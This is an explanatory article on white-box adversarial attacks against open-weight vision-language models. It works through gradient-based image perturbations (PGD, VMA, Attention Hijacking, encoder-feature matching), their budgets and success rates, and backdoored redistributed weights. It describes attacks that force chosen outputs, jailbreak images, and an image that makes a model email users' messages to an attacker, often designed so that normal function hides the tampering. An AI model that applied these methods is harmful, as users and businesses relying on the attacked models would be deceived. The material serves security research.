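# White-box attacks on open-weight vision-language models and the need to preserve their normal function

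## Vision-language models, open weights and the attacker's options

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, moderate content and operate software from screenshots. A VLM computes its output using a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training. Many developers publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can calculate how a small change to any pixel or parameter would alter the probability of a given answer, and can use that calculation to make the model produce text chosen in advance. Security researchers call this a white-box attack.

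Such an attack is of little use if the model visibly breaks, because people then stop relying on it or look for the cause. Much of the difficulty lies in changing one answer without changing the others in a model with billions of parameters.

### From pixels to an answer

Muse Glimmer, a 29.6-billion-parameter model that Meta designed for personal computers, is a convenient example because its developers give the size of the data at each step. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) follows an image of 448 × 448 pixels through the model. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image consists of 602,112 numbers. Software first resizes the image, keeping its proportions, so that it divides evenly into small squares called patches. This image yields 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches of 14 × 14 pixels each. The vision encoder, the part of a VLM that turns an image into numerical features, passes the patches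 through 50 layers of computation and produces a vector (here a list of 1,536 numbers) for each patch.

The projector then maps the image features into the language model's input space. In Muse Glimmer, it merges each 2 × 2 block of neighbouring vectors, which leaves 256, and converts each of these into a vector of 6,656 numbers. The language model receives the image as these converted vectors, called visual tokens. Each of the 202,048 text tokens in the model's vocabulary, mostly words and fragments of words, also has its own vector of 6,656 numbers. The language model's 52 layers process visual and text tokens as one sequence and compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

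A pixel therefore affects the answer through a long, unbroken series of arithmetic operations. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) identify this as a weakness that text-only models lack. An attacker can only change text by replacing whole discrete units, but can make many tiny adjustments to an image at once because pixel values form a high-dimensional and nearly continuous space.

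Not every VLM follows this path exactly. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes the same three modules, but features from three levels of the encoder also go directly into the first three layers of the language model. The 12-billion-parameter model in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind's Gemma team, has no vision encoder. Instead, a single matrix of 35 million parameters maps raw patches into the language model's input space.

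Much of the attack research uses older models such as LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2, which do keep the three-part layout. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists thirteen models of that generation, nine of which use one of two vision encoders. An image that misleads one of those encoders may therefore mislead several models.

### Open weights and open source

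A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public. Many open-weight vision-language models have come out recently. On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which accepts text, images and video. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), its Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to download and modify it and use it commercially. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer carry the same licence. Qwen3-VL comes in sizes from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters and Gemma 4 from 2.3 billion to 31 billion. One family can include both open and closed models. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max, as Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) notes.

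In the stricter sense, "open source" means that outsiders also get what they need to rebuild the model, above all the training code and data. Developers use the term loosely. The Muse Glimmer team calls its model open-source but lists only the full-precision weights, a compressed copy and a small auxiliary network that speeds up text generation as released. Xiaomi released more for Xiaomi-Lens-0, a 4-billion-parameter VLM. ChinaZ's *小米开源40亿参数多模态模型Xiaomi-Lens-0* (2026) lists the weights and the code for training, inference and evaluation, but no training data.

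The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only the architecture and the weights to compute gradients. But an auditor who wants to retrain a model from scratch and compare it with the suspect model also needs the training data.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Ye and colleagues define white-box access as having the model's parameters, architecture and gradients as well as its inputs and outputs, and black-box access as only being able to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box access lies between the two, but the surveys define it differently. Ye and colleagues mean an attacker who knows the architecture or some intermediate features but lacks the full parameters. Liu and colleagues include an attacker who has gradients for the vision encoder alone, or who works on a similar substitute model. Having the encoder's weights lets an attacker compute exact gradients for that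 part of the model, which is impossible from the architecture alone. Gray-box results are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of access the attacker had.

Ye and colleagues also remark that white-box scenarios typically belong to controlled research environments, which is true for proprietary models but seems wrong for open-weight ones. A company may offer the public only a text box and an upload button, but if its service runs an unmodified open model, an attacker who recognises the model already has access to its weights. Researchers have nonetheless paid more attention to black-box attacks. Of 65 works that Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) characterise in detail in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 gray-box and 9 a mixture. The count excludes preprints without peer review.

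The attacker's aim is a separate matter from access. Write F(x; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ on an image x (leaving out the text prompt), and δ for the change the attacker makes to the image. A loss L measures how far the output is from some reference text. In the notation of Jain and colleagues, slightly simplified, the two standard aims are:

- Targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ; θ), y_target), where y_target is the text the attacker wants.
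- Untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ; θ), y_true), where y_true is the correct answer.

An untargeted attack makes sense against a classifier with a fixed list of labels, but less so against a VLM. A VLM can phrase a correct answer in many ways, so a changed output may still be correct, and a random wrong answer rarely benefits anyone. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will usually aim for a specific output. Both surveys treat jailbreaks separately. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants any output that the model's safety training would normally prevent, and may not care about the exact wording.

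The perturbation budget ε limits δ, so that the attacker can't just replace the image with a different one. In the version most relevant here, it caps the change to each pixel value, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers give ε in units of 1/255. A budget of 4/255 allows a change of at most four steps up or down, about 1.6% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124.

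The change allowed per value is small, but it applies to all 602,112 values of a 448 × 448 image at once. With up to nine choices for each value, the number of permitted images has more than 570,000 digits. The attacker uses gradients to search these images for a useful one, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient and then brings the image back within the allowed budget.

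The budget only approximates invisibility, because the same change of four steps may be visible in a clear sky but not in gravel. Another kind of budget caps the number of pixels changed, which permits large changes in a few places.

### Altering the image or altering the model

The loss depends on the image and the parameters, and open weights let an attacker change either. The two changes have different consequences, as a toy model shows. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the model scores it as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (2, −1). Image A, with pixels (3, 4), scores 2. Image B, with pixels (1, 1), scores 1. The attacker wants A to score 3.

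Raising A's first pixel from 3 to 3.5 raises its score to 3, and B's score stays at 1 because the model is unchanged. The attacker can instead leave the images alone and raise the first weight from 2 to 2⅓. A again scores 3, but B's score rises from 1 to 1⅓. A more careful choice of weights, (1, 0), gives A a score of 3 and keeps B's at 1. However, it also raises the score of an image C with pixels (2, 3), which the attacker didn't consider, from 1 to 2.

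An attacker who alters the image downloads the weights, uses them to design an adversarial image and puts it where someone else's unmodified copy of the model will process it, such as on a web page or in a document. The attacker doesn't need to access the victim's computer. The image must still work after any resizing by the victim's software, and it may also have to work on a model somewhat different from the one the attacker used, which is called transfer.

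An attacker can change an open model's weights and redistribute the result. This does not look unusual, because open models' licences permit people to modify and republish them. Qwen's page for Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes an instruction that users can paste into a coding agent to train the model further and publish the result. A malicious publisher could hide a backdoor in such a variant, a change that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present.

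The victim is usually someone who made neither the image nor the model. The victim of an adversarial image is the user whose assistant reads a page containing it, or a business that acts on the model's answer. The victims of an altered model are the people who download it and the customers of any product that contains it.

IT之家's *已深度服务微信电商数百个业务流程，微信开源 WeMM-Ecom 多模态基础模型家族* (2026) reports that Tencent's WeChat team built its WeMM-Ecom shopping models on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5, and that they now handle about a billion calls a day. Xiaomi-Lens-0 is also based on Qwen3.5, and ChinaZ reports that it already powers a feature on Xiaomi phones. There is no sign that anyone tampered with either model, but few of their users could name or inspect the model they were built on.

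"Preserved function" means different things for altered images and altered models. When the attacker alters an image, it means that the model's answers about that image stay appropriate except where the attacker wants them changed. If the picture shows a red car and the attacker wants a false statement about its price, the model should still answer "red" when a user asks about the colour. For an altered model, it means unchanged clean performance, which is the same scores as before on inputs that contain no attack. Image B in the toy example illustrates this second meaning.

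An attacker needs to preserve the model's normal function because users and developers would otherwise notice that something was wrong. A user who asks a simple question about a photograph and gets nonsense will distrust the photograph or the model. Developers considering a modified model compare it with the original. Xiaomi, for example, advertises that Xiaomi-Lens-0 answers 50.6% of questions correctly on CountQA, a counting test, against 43.8% for its base model. A variant that scored several points lower than the original on standard tests would get few downloads and raise some suspicion.

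How much an attacker needs to preserve the model's normal function depends on the target. An attacker who wants only one action from an unmonitored automated agent can tolerate more disruption to the model's other behavior than one whose target will chat with the model about the image for ten minutes.

### Why the size of the model matters

Computing gradients takes memory and time because the calculation runs forward through the model and then back. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, gives the download size of the open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as 807 gigabytes. That model activates only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters on each pass, which saves computation, but the attacker must still store all the weights. Altering an image takes less memory and time than retraining every weight, because the attacker needs gradients only for the pixels. Retraining requires a gradient for each parameter, and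 common training methods store additional numbers as well.

Still, cost does little to stop an attacker. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the uncompressed weights at 64 gigabytes for the 31-billion-parameter model and 4.6 gigabytes for the smallest. The attacker can also choose whichever model the victims use.

Having several components to choose among is a larger difficulty for an attacker, but also an opportunity. An attacker can target the final text, which means working through the entire model, or stop at the features that the encoder or the projector produces. Stopping at the encoder is attractive because it is small, with about 6% of the parameters in Muse Glimmer, under 2% in the largest Gemma 4 and roughly 0.2% in the largest Qwen3-VL. Gemma 4's 12-billion-parameter model has no separate encoder, so it does not offer this shortcut. Someone who alters weights must also choose where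 to intervene, and has to guess which parts produce the behaviour they want to change and which produce everything else.

"Everything else" is the hardest part to define. The toy model had only two weights, so meeting two demands (a new score for A, the old score for B) determined both weights, and C had to change. A real VLM has billions of weights, which leaves far more room, but it also has far more to preserve. The Muse Glimmer team reports 28 measures on its main scorecard, from reading charts to writing code, and says the model supports about 140 languages. Users will also ask questions that no scorecard contains. An attacker can hold fixed only the behaviours they think to check, and has to hope that the others don't change.

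## How gradients turn a chosen answer into a change of pixels

A VLM gives every possible answer some probability, including absurd ones. If a user shows it a photograph of a red car and asks about the colour, "red" gets a high probability and "The shop is closed" gets a tiny but nonzero one. An attacker with the weights can adjust the pixels until the absurd answer becomes the most likely. Researchers call this an output-space attack because the attacker optimises the probability of the model's output text rather than the encoder's features.

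### Scoring a chosen answer

The model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Write q for the question and y₁, …, yₘ for the tokens of the target text, with x and δ again standing for the image and the change to it. The attacker's objective is:

- Choose δ to maximise log p(y₁ | q, x + δ) + log p(y₂ | y₁, q, x + δ) + … + log p(yₘ | y₁ … yₘ₋₁, q, x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

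In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) negate this objective to get a loss to minimise.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Suppose the four words of "The shop is closed" are one token each, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.0036 and the sum of the logarithms is about −5.6, of which "shop" contributes −4.6. Raising "shop" from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the sum by 2.3, while raising "closed" from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it by less than 0.1. The optimisation therefore focuses mainly on the words to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities.

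A model normally writes an answer in a chain of runs, one for each token. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attention Hijacking* that computing gradients through the whole chain takes a lot of computation and that the steps can't run in parallel. Attackers avoid this problem with teacher forcing. They feed the target text into the model as though it had already written it, and a single run gives the probability of each of the m target tokens at its position. The probability of "Shop" is calculated as if "The" were already there, even if the model would have begun with "Red".

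When the attack is in use, the model has to produce the target without being given the correct words. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model reproduces the target exactly as long as each target token ranks first at its position. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of an exact copy is the product of the probabilities of all the target tokens. At 0.95 per token, a ten-token target comes out intact about 60% of the time, and a twenty-token target only about 36% of the time. This is one reason why long targets are harder.

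### One step of projected gradient descent

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each pixel value. Each derivative gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Write xₖ for the altered image after k steps, starting from x₀ = x, and gₖ for the gradient at xₖ. Wang, Liu and colleagues write out one step of PGD as:

- xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α · sign(gₖ), x − ε, x + ε)

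The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far every value moves, and the minus sign makes the loss fall. If a value moves outside the budget, the clip function returns it to the nearest edge. The budget is always measured from the original image x, so repeated steps can't carry the image beyond it.

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 1/255. If the derivative is positive, raising the red value would raise the loss, so the step lowers it to 119. Three more steps in the same direction bring it to 116. A fifth would bring it to 115, but the clip returns it to 116. Each step uses only the derivative's sign, so its size is the same whether the derivative is 0.3 or 0.0003. Because the budget limits each value separately, moving a value that has a small effect doesn't reduce how far the others can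 move.

### Why imperceptible changes add up

A linear model illustrates how much such a change can affect the score. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the model's score is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value by 4/255, or about 0.0157, changes the score by only 0.0000157.

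If the attacker moves all 150,528 pixel values by 4/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score, and the total increase is 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157 ≈ 2.36. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the change in score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0157 ≈ 0.006. The attacker's effect is 388 times that standard deviation, even though both methods change every value by the same amount and a person would probably see faint noise or nothing at all in either image.

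If the score is the logarithm of the odds of the target word against its only alternative, a rise of 2.36 multiplies those odds by about 10.6. This would raise the target word's probability from 10% to 54%, for example.

The toy example leaves out most of the difficulties of the real problem. Its derivatives are fixed weights, so a single step of size ε reaches the best image within the budget. In a real VLM, the derivatives change as the image changes, so a direction that helps at first may soon make the result worse. The same pixels must also raise the probabilities of several tokens at once, and some pixel values are already at 0 or 255 and can move only one way.

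Schlarmann and Hein measured how many steps it takes to attack a real model. They attacked 100 photographs with a budget of only 1/255, trying to make the model produce exact captions. No attack had succeeded after 10 steps, but 12% had after 100, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Their untargeted attack, which only had to spoil the caption, was far quicker because many more directions lead away from the right caption than toward one particular wrong one. It lowered the caption score from about 74 after one step to 39 after ten, on a scale where unrelated captions score about 3.

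### What the gradient saves

With white-box access, an attacker can compute the whole gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the model, which together take about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Without it, the obvious method is to change each pixel value in turn, run the model and record the change in the loss. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, one gradient then takes 150,529 runs, including one on the unchanged image, and a 500-step attack would take about 75 million runs.

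A cheaper method changes all the values at once in a random direction. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, use an old estimator of this kind and call the resulting attack ZO-SPSA. They draw a random number Δᵢ for each pixel value, compute the loss L a tiny distance h along that direction and the same distance against it, and estimate the derivative for value i as:

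- ĝᵢ = [L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔᵢ)

Two runs of the model give an estimate for every pixel value, however many there are, but the estimates are very noisy. In the linear toy, with each Δᵢ equal to +1 or −1, the estimate for one value is its own weight (0.001 in size) plus noise from the other 150,527 values, with a standard deviation of about 0.39. The estimate has the right sign about 50.1% of the time. A step based on these estimates still raises the score on average, but by only about 1/490 as much as a true gradient step of the same size.

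Guan and colleagues found a much smaller gap in practice. They compared two jailbreak attacks, ZO-SPSA and an earlier white-box attack they call VAJA. ZO-SPSA needed 50,000 iterations to get results comparable to those VAJA got in 5,000, and it took six to eight times as long. It used less memory, because a forward pass doesn't have to store the intermediate results that a backward pass needs.

| Model | White-box memory | White-box time | ZO-SPSA memory | ZO-SPSA time |
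|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32 GB | 9 hours | 16 GB | 55 hours |
| LLaVA | 62 GB | 6 hours | 30 GB | 48 hours |
| InstructBLIP | 38 GB | 3 hours | 29 GB | 22 hours |

(For MiniGPT-4, the paper's text gives 5 hours where its table gives 55. The 5 is presumably a slip, since the same passage says that the method takes much longer.)

The success rates compare less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Guan and colleagues report results on MiniGPT-4 for four categories of harmful request. With pixel changes limited to 32/255, the white-box attack led in all four, by 3 to 23 percentage points. With a limit of 64/255, ZO-SPSA led by about 15 points in two categories and trailed by 1 to 4 in the others. With no limit, the two attacks were within 4 points of each other in every category.

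These differences are hard to trust because the test set has only 40 requests. In one category, the white-box attack's success fell from 73% to 53% when the budget doubled from 32/255 to 64/255. A larger budget permits every image that the smaller one does, so a perfect optimiser could not do worse with it. Swings of this size probably come from imperfect optimisation and the small sample. A larger test measured how often replies to 1,225 prompts were toxic. At every budget, the white-box attack beat ZO-SPSA on MiniGPT-4 (67% to 47% at 64/255), while ZO-SPSA led on LLaVA.

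The gradient saves time, but it uses more memory and doesn't guarantee a better final image. The difference in iterations is tenfold rather than the hundreds the toy example suggests, perhaps partly because a jailbreak can succeed through many different replies. An attack that needs one exact sentence might show a wider gap. A budget of 64/255 lets each pixel value change by a quarter of its full range, which few people would overlook.

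ZO-SPSA needs the value of the loss, and therefore the probability that the model gives to texts the attacker chooses. A chat window doesn't display these probabilities, so ZO-SPSA is not quite a black-box attack in the strict sense, where the attacker only sends inputs and sees outputs. Someone who has downloaded the weights can easily compute these probabilities, so the method may be most useful to an attacker who has an open model but lacks the memory to compute gradients.

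### Forcing a fixed string

Researchers first applied these methods to VLMs in quick succession in 2023. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether safety training holds up against inputs designed to defeat it. The attack algorithms of the time mostly failed on text-only models. But brute force found successful inputs where the algorithms had found none, so the failures were weak evidence that the models were safe. Attacks using images worked easily. The researchers suspected that better text attacks would eventually give as much control as image attacks.

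In the earlier work the attacker was the model's own user, whereas Schlarmann and Hein considered an honest user who comes across an image that someone else has altered, so they limited pixel changes to 1/255 or 4/255. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open 9-billion-parameter model that feeds image features into extra layers of its language model instead of using visual tokens. They used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, ran it for 500 steps and counted a success whenever the output contained the target caption.

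The length of the target text greatly affected success at the smaller budget. At 1/255, a four-word request to reset a password succeeded on 52% of images, while an eight-word false claim about a vaccine succeeded on 4%. At 4/255, the rates were 100% and 84%. OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example images before the main image. When the attacker could alter four of these as well, success at 1/255 rose to 86% for the short target and 23% for the long one.

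All of these attacks assumed one fixed prompt. An attacker who puts an image on a web page doesn't know what its readers will ask. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, addressed this by adding up the loss over many different user inputs:

- Choose the image x to minimise the sum of L(x, q, B(q)) over all inputs q in a training set.

B(q) is the text the attacker wants the model to output for input q. It can be the same for every input or depend on the input. In one experiment, the desired reply was a command to email the user's message to the attacker.

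For the fixed-string version, they trained images against a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA using instructions from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers unrelated to the images. They trained for up to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, kept the version that did best on 100 further instructions, and tested it on 1,000 more. Only an exact copy of the target string counted as a success, because a garbled web address would be useless and might make the user suspicious.

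The best fixed-string images succeeded on 100% of the test instructions, although the researchers found no working image under their tightest limit on pixel changes. They also tried patches, which confine the changes to a small square, as if an attacker controlled one picture within a screenshot. A leading text-based attack did worse than the images.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, returned to single questions and worked on the optimiser. They report that plain PGD failed to force exact outputs from LLaVA on random pairs of prompts and images. Their replacement, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), differs in two ways. It uses Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps running averages of past derivatives and sets a separate step size for each value. It also does away with clipping, by expressing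 each pixel value through an unrestricted number z:

- pixel value = lower limit + σ(z) × (upper limit − lower limit)

The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so the image always stays within the budget. For the red value of 120 with limits of 116 and 124, z = 0 gives 120 and z = 2 gives about 123.

They tested VMA on four open models with 500 combinations of 5 prompts, 10 images and 10 target texts. GPT-4o judged whether each reply had been manipulated towards the target, which is a looser criterion than an exact match. The paper reports an average success rate of 90.25%, but the entries in its table average 90.75%. The table's rows for Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical in four of their five entries, which may be a copying error. Neither issue changes the overall result of about nine successes in ten.

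Many kinds of misbehaviour amount to producing a particular text, so Wang, Wang and colleagues could use the same method for several of them. With a budget of 4/255, they made the four models refuse between 88% and 97% of questions the models would normally answer. An attacker can also suppress the token that ends an answer. At the same budget, more than 70% of such attempts kept the models writing up to the 10,000-token limit. The researchers acknowledge that VMA becomes less reliable as the target text grows longer.

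PGD seems able to do this, despite the claim that it can't. Schlarmann and Hein had succeeded with a variant of it, and when Wang, Liu and colleagues ran PGD themselves, it forced exact outputs from LLaVA-1.5 in 69% of cases and from InternVL-2.5 in 93%. They found that the fixed step size causes the problem. The loss falls steadily at first, but after 100 to 200 steps it begins to oscillate, and the attack alternates between success and failure. Dividing the step size by ten every 100 steps largely fixed this.

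These attacks still work on models without special defences. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted-caption attacks succeed close to 100% of the time against LLaVA with its original vision encoder.

### One image and many questions

An image that forces the target in reply to one question often fails when the user asks another. In the linear toy, suppose the target wins if the image's contribution and the question's contribution add up to more than zero. The altered image contributes 2.36. The attacker's question contributes −2, so the total is 0.36 and the attack succeeds. Another question contributes −3, so the total is −0.64 and the model gives some other answer. The optimisation adds little further margin because the loss is already low once the target is very likely for the one question it includes.

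Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. A language model computes each new token from a weighted mixture of the earlier ones, and the weights are called attention. Each layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, in units called heads. In InternVL-2.5, they saw some heads in the middle layers shift their attention from the question to the image as the optimisation went on. This pattern held for new questions on which the altered image still worked, but not for those on which it failed.

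Their attack, Attention Hijacking, adds a second term to the loss to force the pattern. It selects a random 40% of the heads in every layer. For each selected head and each target token, it divides the average attention on a visual token by the average attention on a text token to get a ratio R. If R is below a threshold r, the loss includes a penalty of (r − R)². They set r to 1.5, so a ratio of 0.5 adds a penalty of 1, and a ratio of 1.5 or above adds none. The attack also optimises over three wordings of the question instead of one.

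They compared the methods on 100 pairs of images and questions. Each image also came with five rewordings of its question and five unrelated questions taken from other images. The budget was 16/255. The five target texts ranged from a single word to a 17-word sentence. An output counted only if it matched the target character for character.

| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
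|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | PGD | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| | VMA | 98.8% | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

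VMA is better than PGD at the question it was optimised for and usually worse at all others, perhaps because it fits that question more closely. In a separate test on InternVL-2.5, removing the attention term cut success on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14%, whereas going back to a single wording cut it only to 96%. The term adds little computation or memory. With one wording, the attack takes 12% more time per step and 4% more memory than PGD. With three wordings, it takes about 3.5 times as long.

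The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. The researchers tried a penalty that pushed all attention onto the visual tokens and spread it evenly among them. It reached only 20% on unrelated questions, barely more than having no attention term, though it should have worked if attention to the image were all that mattered. The penalty may have been too strict for the optimiser to satisfy while also optimising for the target text, but the paper doesn't establish whether this was the cause.

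It also does not compare Attention Hijacking with Bailey and colleagues' earlier remedy of training on thousands of different instructions. The other attacks were given at most a few extra wordings, which raised PGD's success rate on unrelated questions from 1% to 12%. Attention Hijacking, however, did slightly worse with six wordings than with three, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of satisfying them all with one image.

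An attack that works across many questions disrupts the model's normal function. If InternVL-2.5 answers 95.7% of unrelated questions with the attacker's sentence, it can answer at most 4.3% of them properly, and a user who asks two or three questions will notice. The older attacks are less conspicuous. PGD's image forced the target on only 3.5% of unrelated questions, and Wang, Liu and colleagues observed normal responses among the rest, although they didn't measure how good those were.

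There is some reason to doubt that they were all good. Wang, Wang and colleagues print a photograph of an aeroplane, altered so that models deny there is one. After the denial, DeepSeek-VL described a distorted, pixelated pattern on a blue surface. LLaVA, made to deny that a photograph showed a train, described a truck on a dirt road. The changes evidently affected more than the one sentence the attacker chose.

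A fixed answer can still serve some purposes. Forced refusals, for instance, look like ordinary caution, at least for a while. But the objective doesn't reward correct answers to other questions. An attacker who wants those answers to stay appropriate must include them in the objective, as Bailey and colleagues do when they train an image to imitate the effect of a written instruction.

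## Attacking one component instead of the whole model

An output-space attack computes gradients through the whole VLM, including the language model, which is usually by far the largest part. An attacker can avoid this because the language model receives the image only as visual tokens. If a photograph of a dog produced exactly the same visual tokens as a photograph of a cat, the language model would answer every question as if it had received the cat. In a representation-space attack, the attacker therefore alters one image, the source, until the model computes similar features from it and from a chosen target image.

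The attack needs neither a question nor a target text, so it avoids the problem that an image optimised for one question often fails on others. But it is designed to replace the whole picture, so an attacker who wants to change only the colour of the dog's collar would also change the animal and its surroundings.

### Matching the features of another image

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes an early version of this approach that doesn't require the victim's weights. A text-to-image generator first makes a picture of the text the attacker wants the victim to produce. The attack then changes each pixel value in a photograph by at most 8/255 to move the photograph's embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the image) toward the generated picture's. Both embeddings come from CLIP, a public encoder trained to match images with captions,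 so the attack depends on the victim's encoder working similarly.

With open weights, the attacker can use the victim's own encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did this with four open models. Writing v(x) for the features that the encoder computes from an image x, their targeted objective is:

- Choose δ to minimise MSE(v(x + δ), v(x_target)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

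The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. If the source image has features (0, 1, 1) and the target image has features (2, 0, 1), the error is (4 + 1 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.67. An altered image with features (1.5, 0.5, 1) reduces the error to about 0.17. The gradient passes from this error back through the encoder to the pixels, without going through the language model.

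For an untargeted attack, Zini and colleagues maximise the distance between the attacked image's features and the source image's features. They start from a copy of the source image with a tiny amount of random noise added. Without the noise, the distance and its gradient would both be zero, and the attack could not start.

The effect of an attack on an encoder depends on which features it targets. CLIP computes one vector for each patch and another, the class token, that summarises the image. Early attacks targeted the class token, although models such as LLaVA pass the patch vectors to the language model. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under its assumptions, attacking the class token of an encoder with 256 patches moves the patch vectors at most about 3/16 as far as it moves the class token.

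Mei and colleagues also prefer cosine similarity to squared distance. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and not their lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical even though their mean squared error is 12.5. The researchers argue that an attack can raise the squared distance by greatly changing a few numbers that may have little effect on the projector's output. This argument, which they made for an untargeted attack, is weaker for a targeted one, where the squared distance is close to zero only if every number is close to its target.

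### What the shortcut saves

Zini and colleagues attacked four models whose encoders hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. They measured memory use on the two models with the highest encoder shares, using a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. Computing gradients through the whole model used 44–47% of that memory (about 35 to 38 GB), while computing them only through the encoder used 13–16% (about 10 to 13 GB).

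On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack produced an adversarial image in about 100 seconds, whereas the full-model attack ran for more than 20 minutes without success. Because the full-model attack never finished, these times don't show how much faster the encoder attack is. Full-model attacks can work on this model family. Wang, Liu and colleagues forced exact sentences from Qwen2.5-VL in up to 88% of cases, so the failed run may reflect poor settings. Mei and colleagues compared two successful attacks and found their encoder attack about eight times faster than Schlarmann and Hein's full-model attack.

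Mei and colleagues compared untargeted attacks, which are much easier than targeted ones. With budgets of at most 4/255, they cut captioning scores by up to 94.5% and question-answering scores by up to 75.7%, using the same altered image for both tasks. Images optimised to spoil captions by attacking the full model did little harm to question answering, and vice versa.

Zini and colleagues found the same gap between untargeted and targeted attacks. They paired 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen target images and ran 50 steps on each pair. The model described each altered image in one sentence. A small language model then judged whether that description matched the target image's description, for the targeted attack, or differed from the original description, for the untargeted attack.

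| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.10 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The budgets look small because the paper gives them as fractions of the full range. In the usual units, 0.05 is about 13/255, more than three times the 4/255 common in other work, and 0.20 is 51/255. Zini and colleagues call their changes imperceptible, which is plausible for the smallest budget but hard to believe for the largest.

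Quadrupling the budget did not raise targeted success on Phi-3.5-Vision at all, although the untargeted attack shows that small changes easily move this model's features. Zini and colleagues take the low success rate as a sign of robustness, but the optimiser may instead have been unable to use the larger budget. It ran for only fifty steps, and the paper describes those steps inconsistently. The text names a method that moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, but the pseudocode multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, which could make the steps too small to use up even the smallest budget.

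### Aligning every visual token

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, moved the comparison to the visual tokens, after the projector. Their attack, TokRA (token-level representation alignment), relies on each visual token corresponding to a fixed block of the image. If the source and target images have the same size, the tenth token of each covers the same block, whatever the pictures show, so the attack can compare the tokens one by one.

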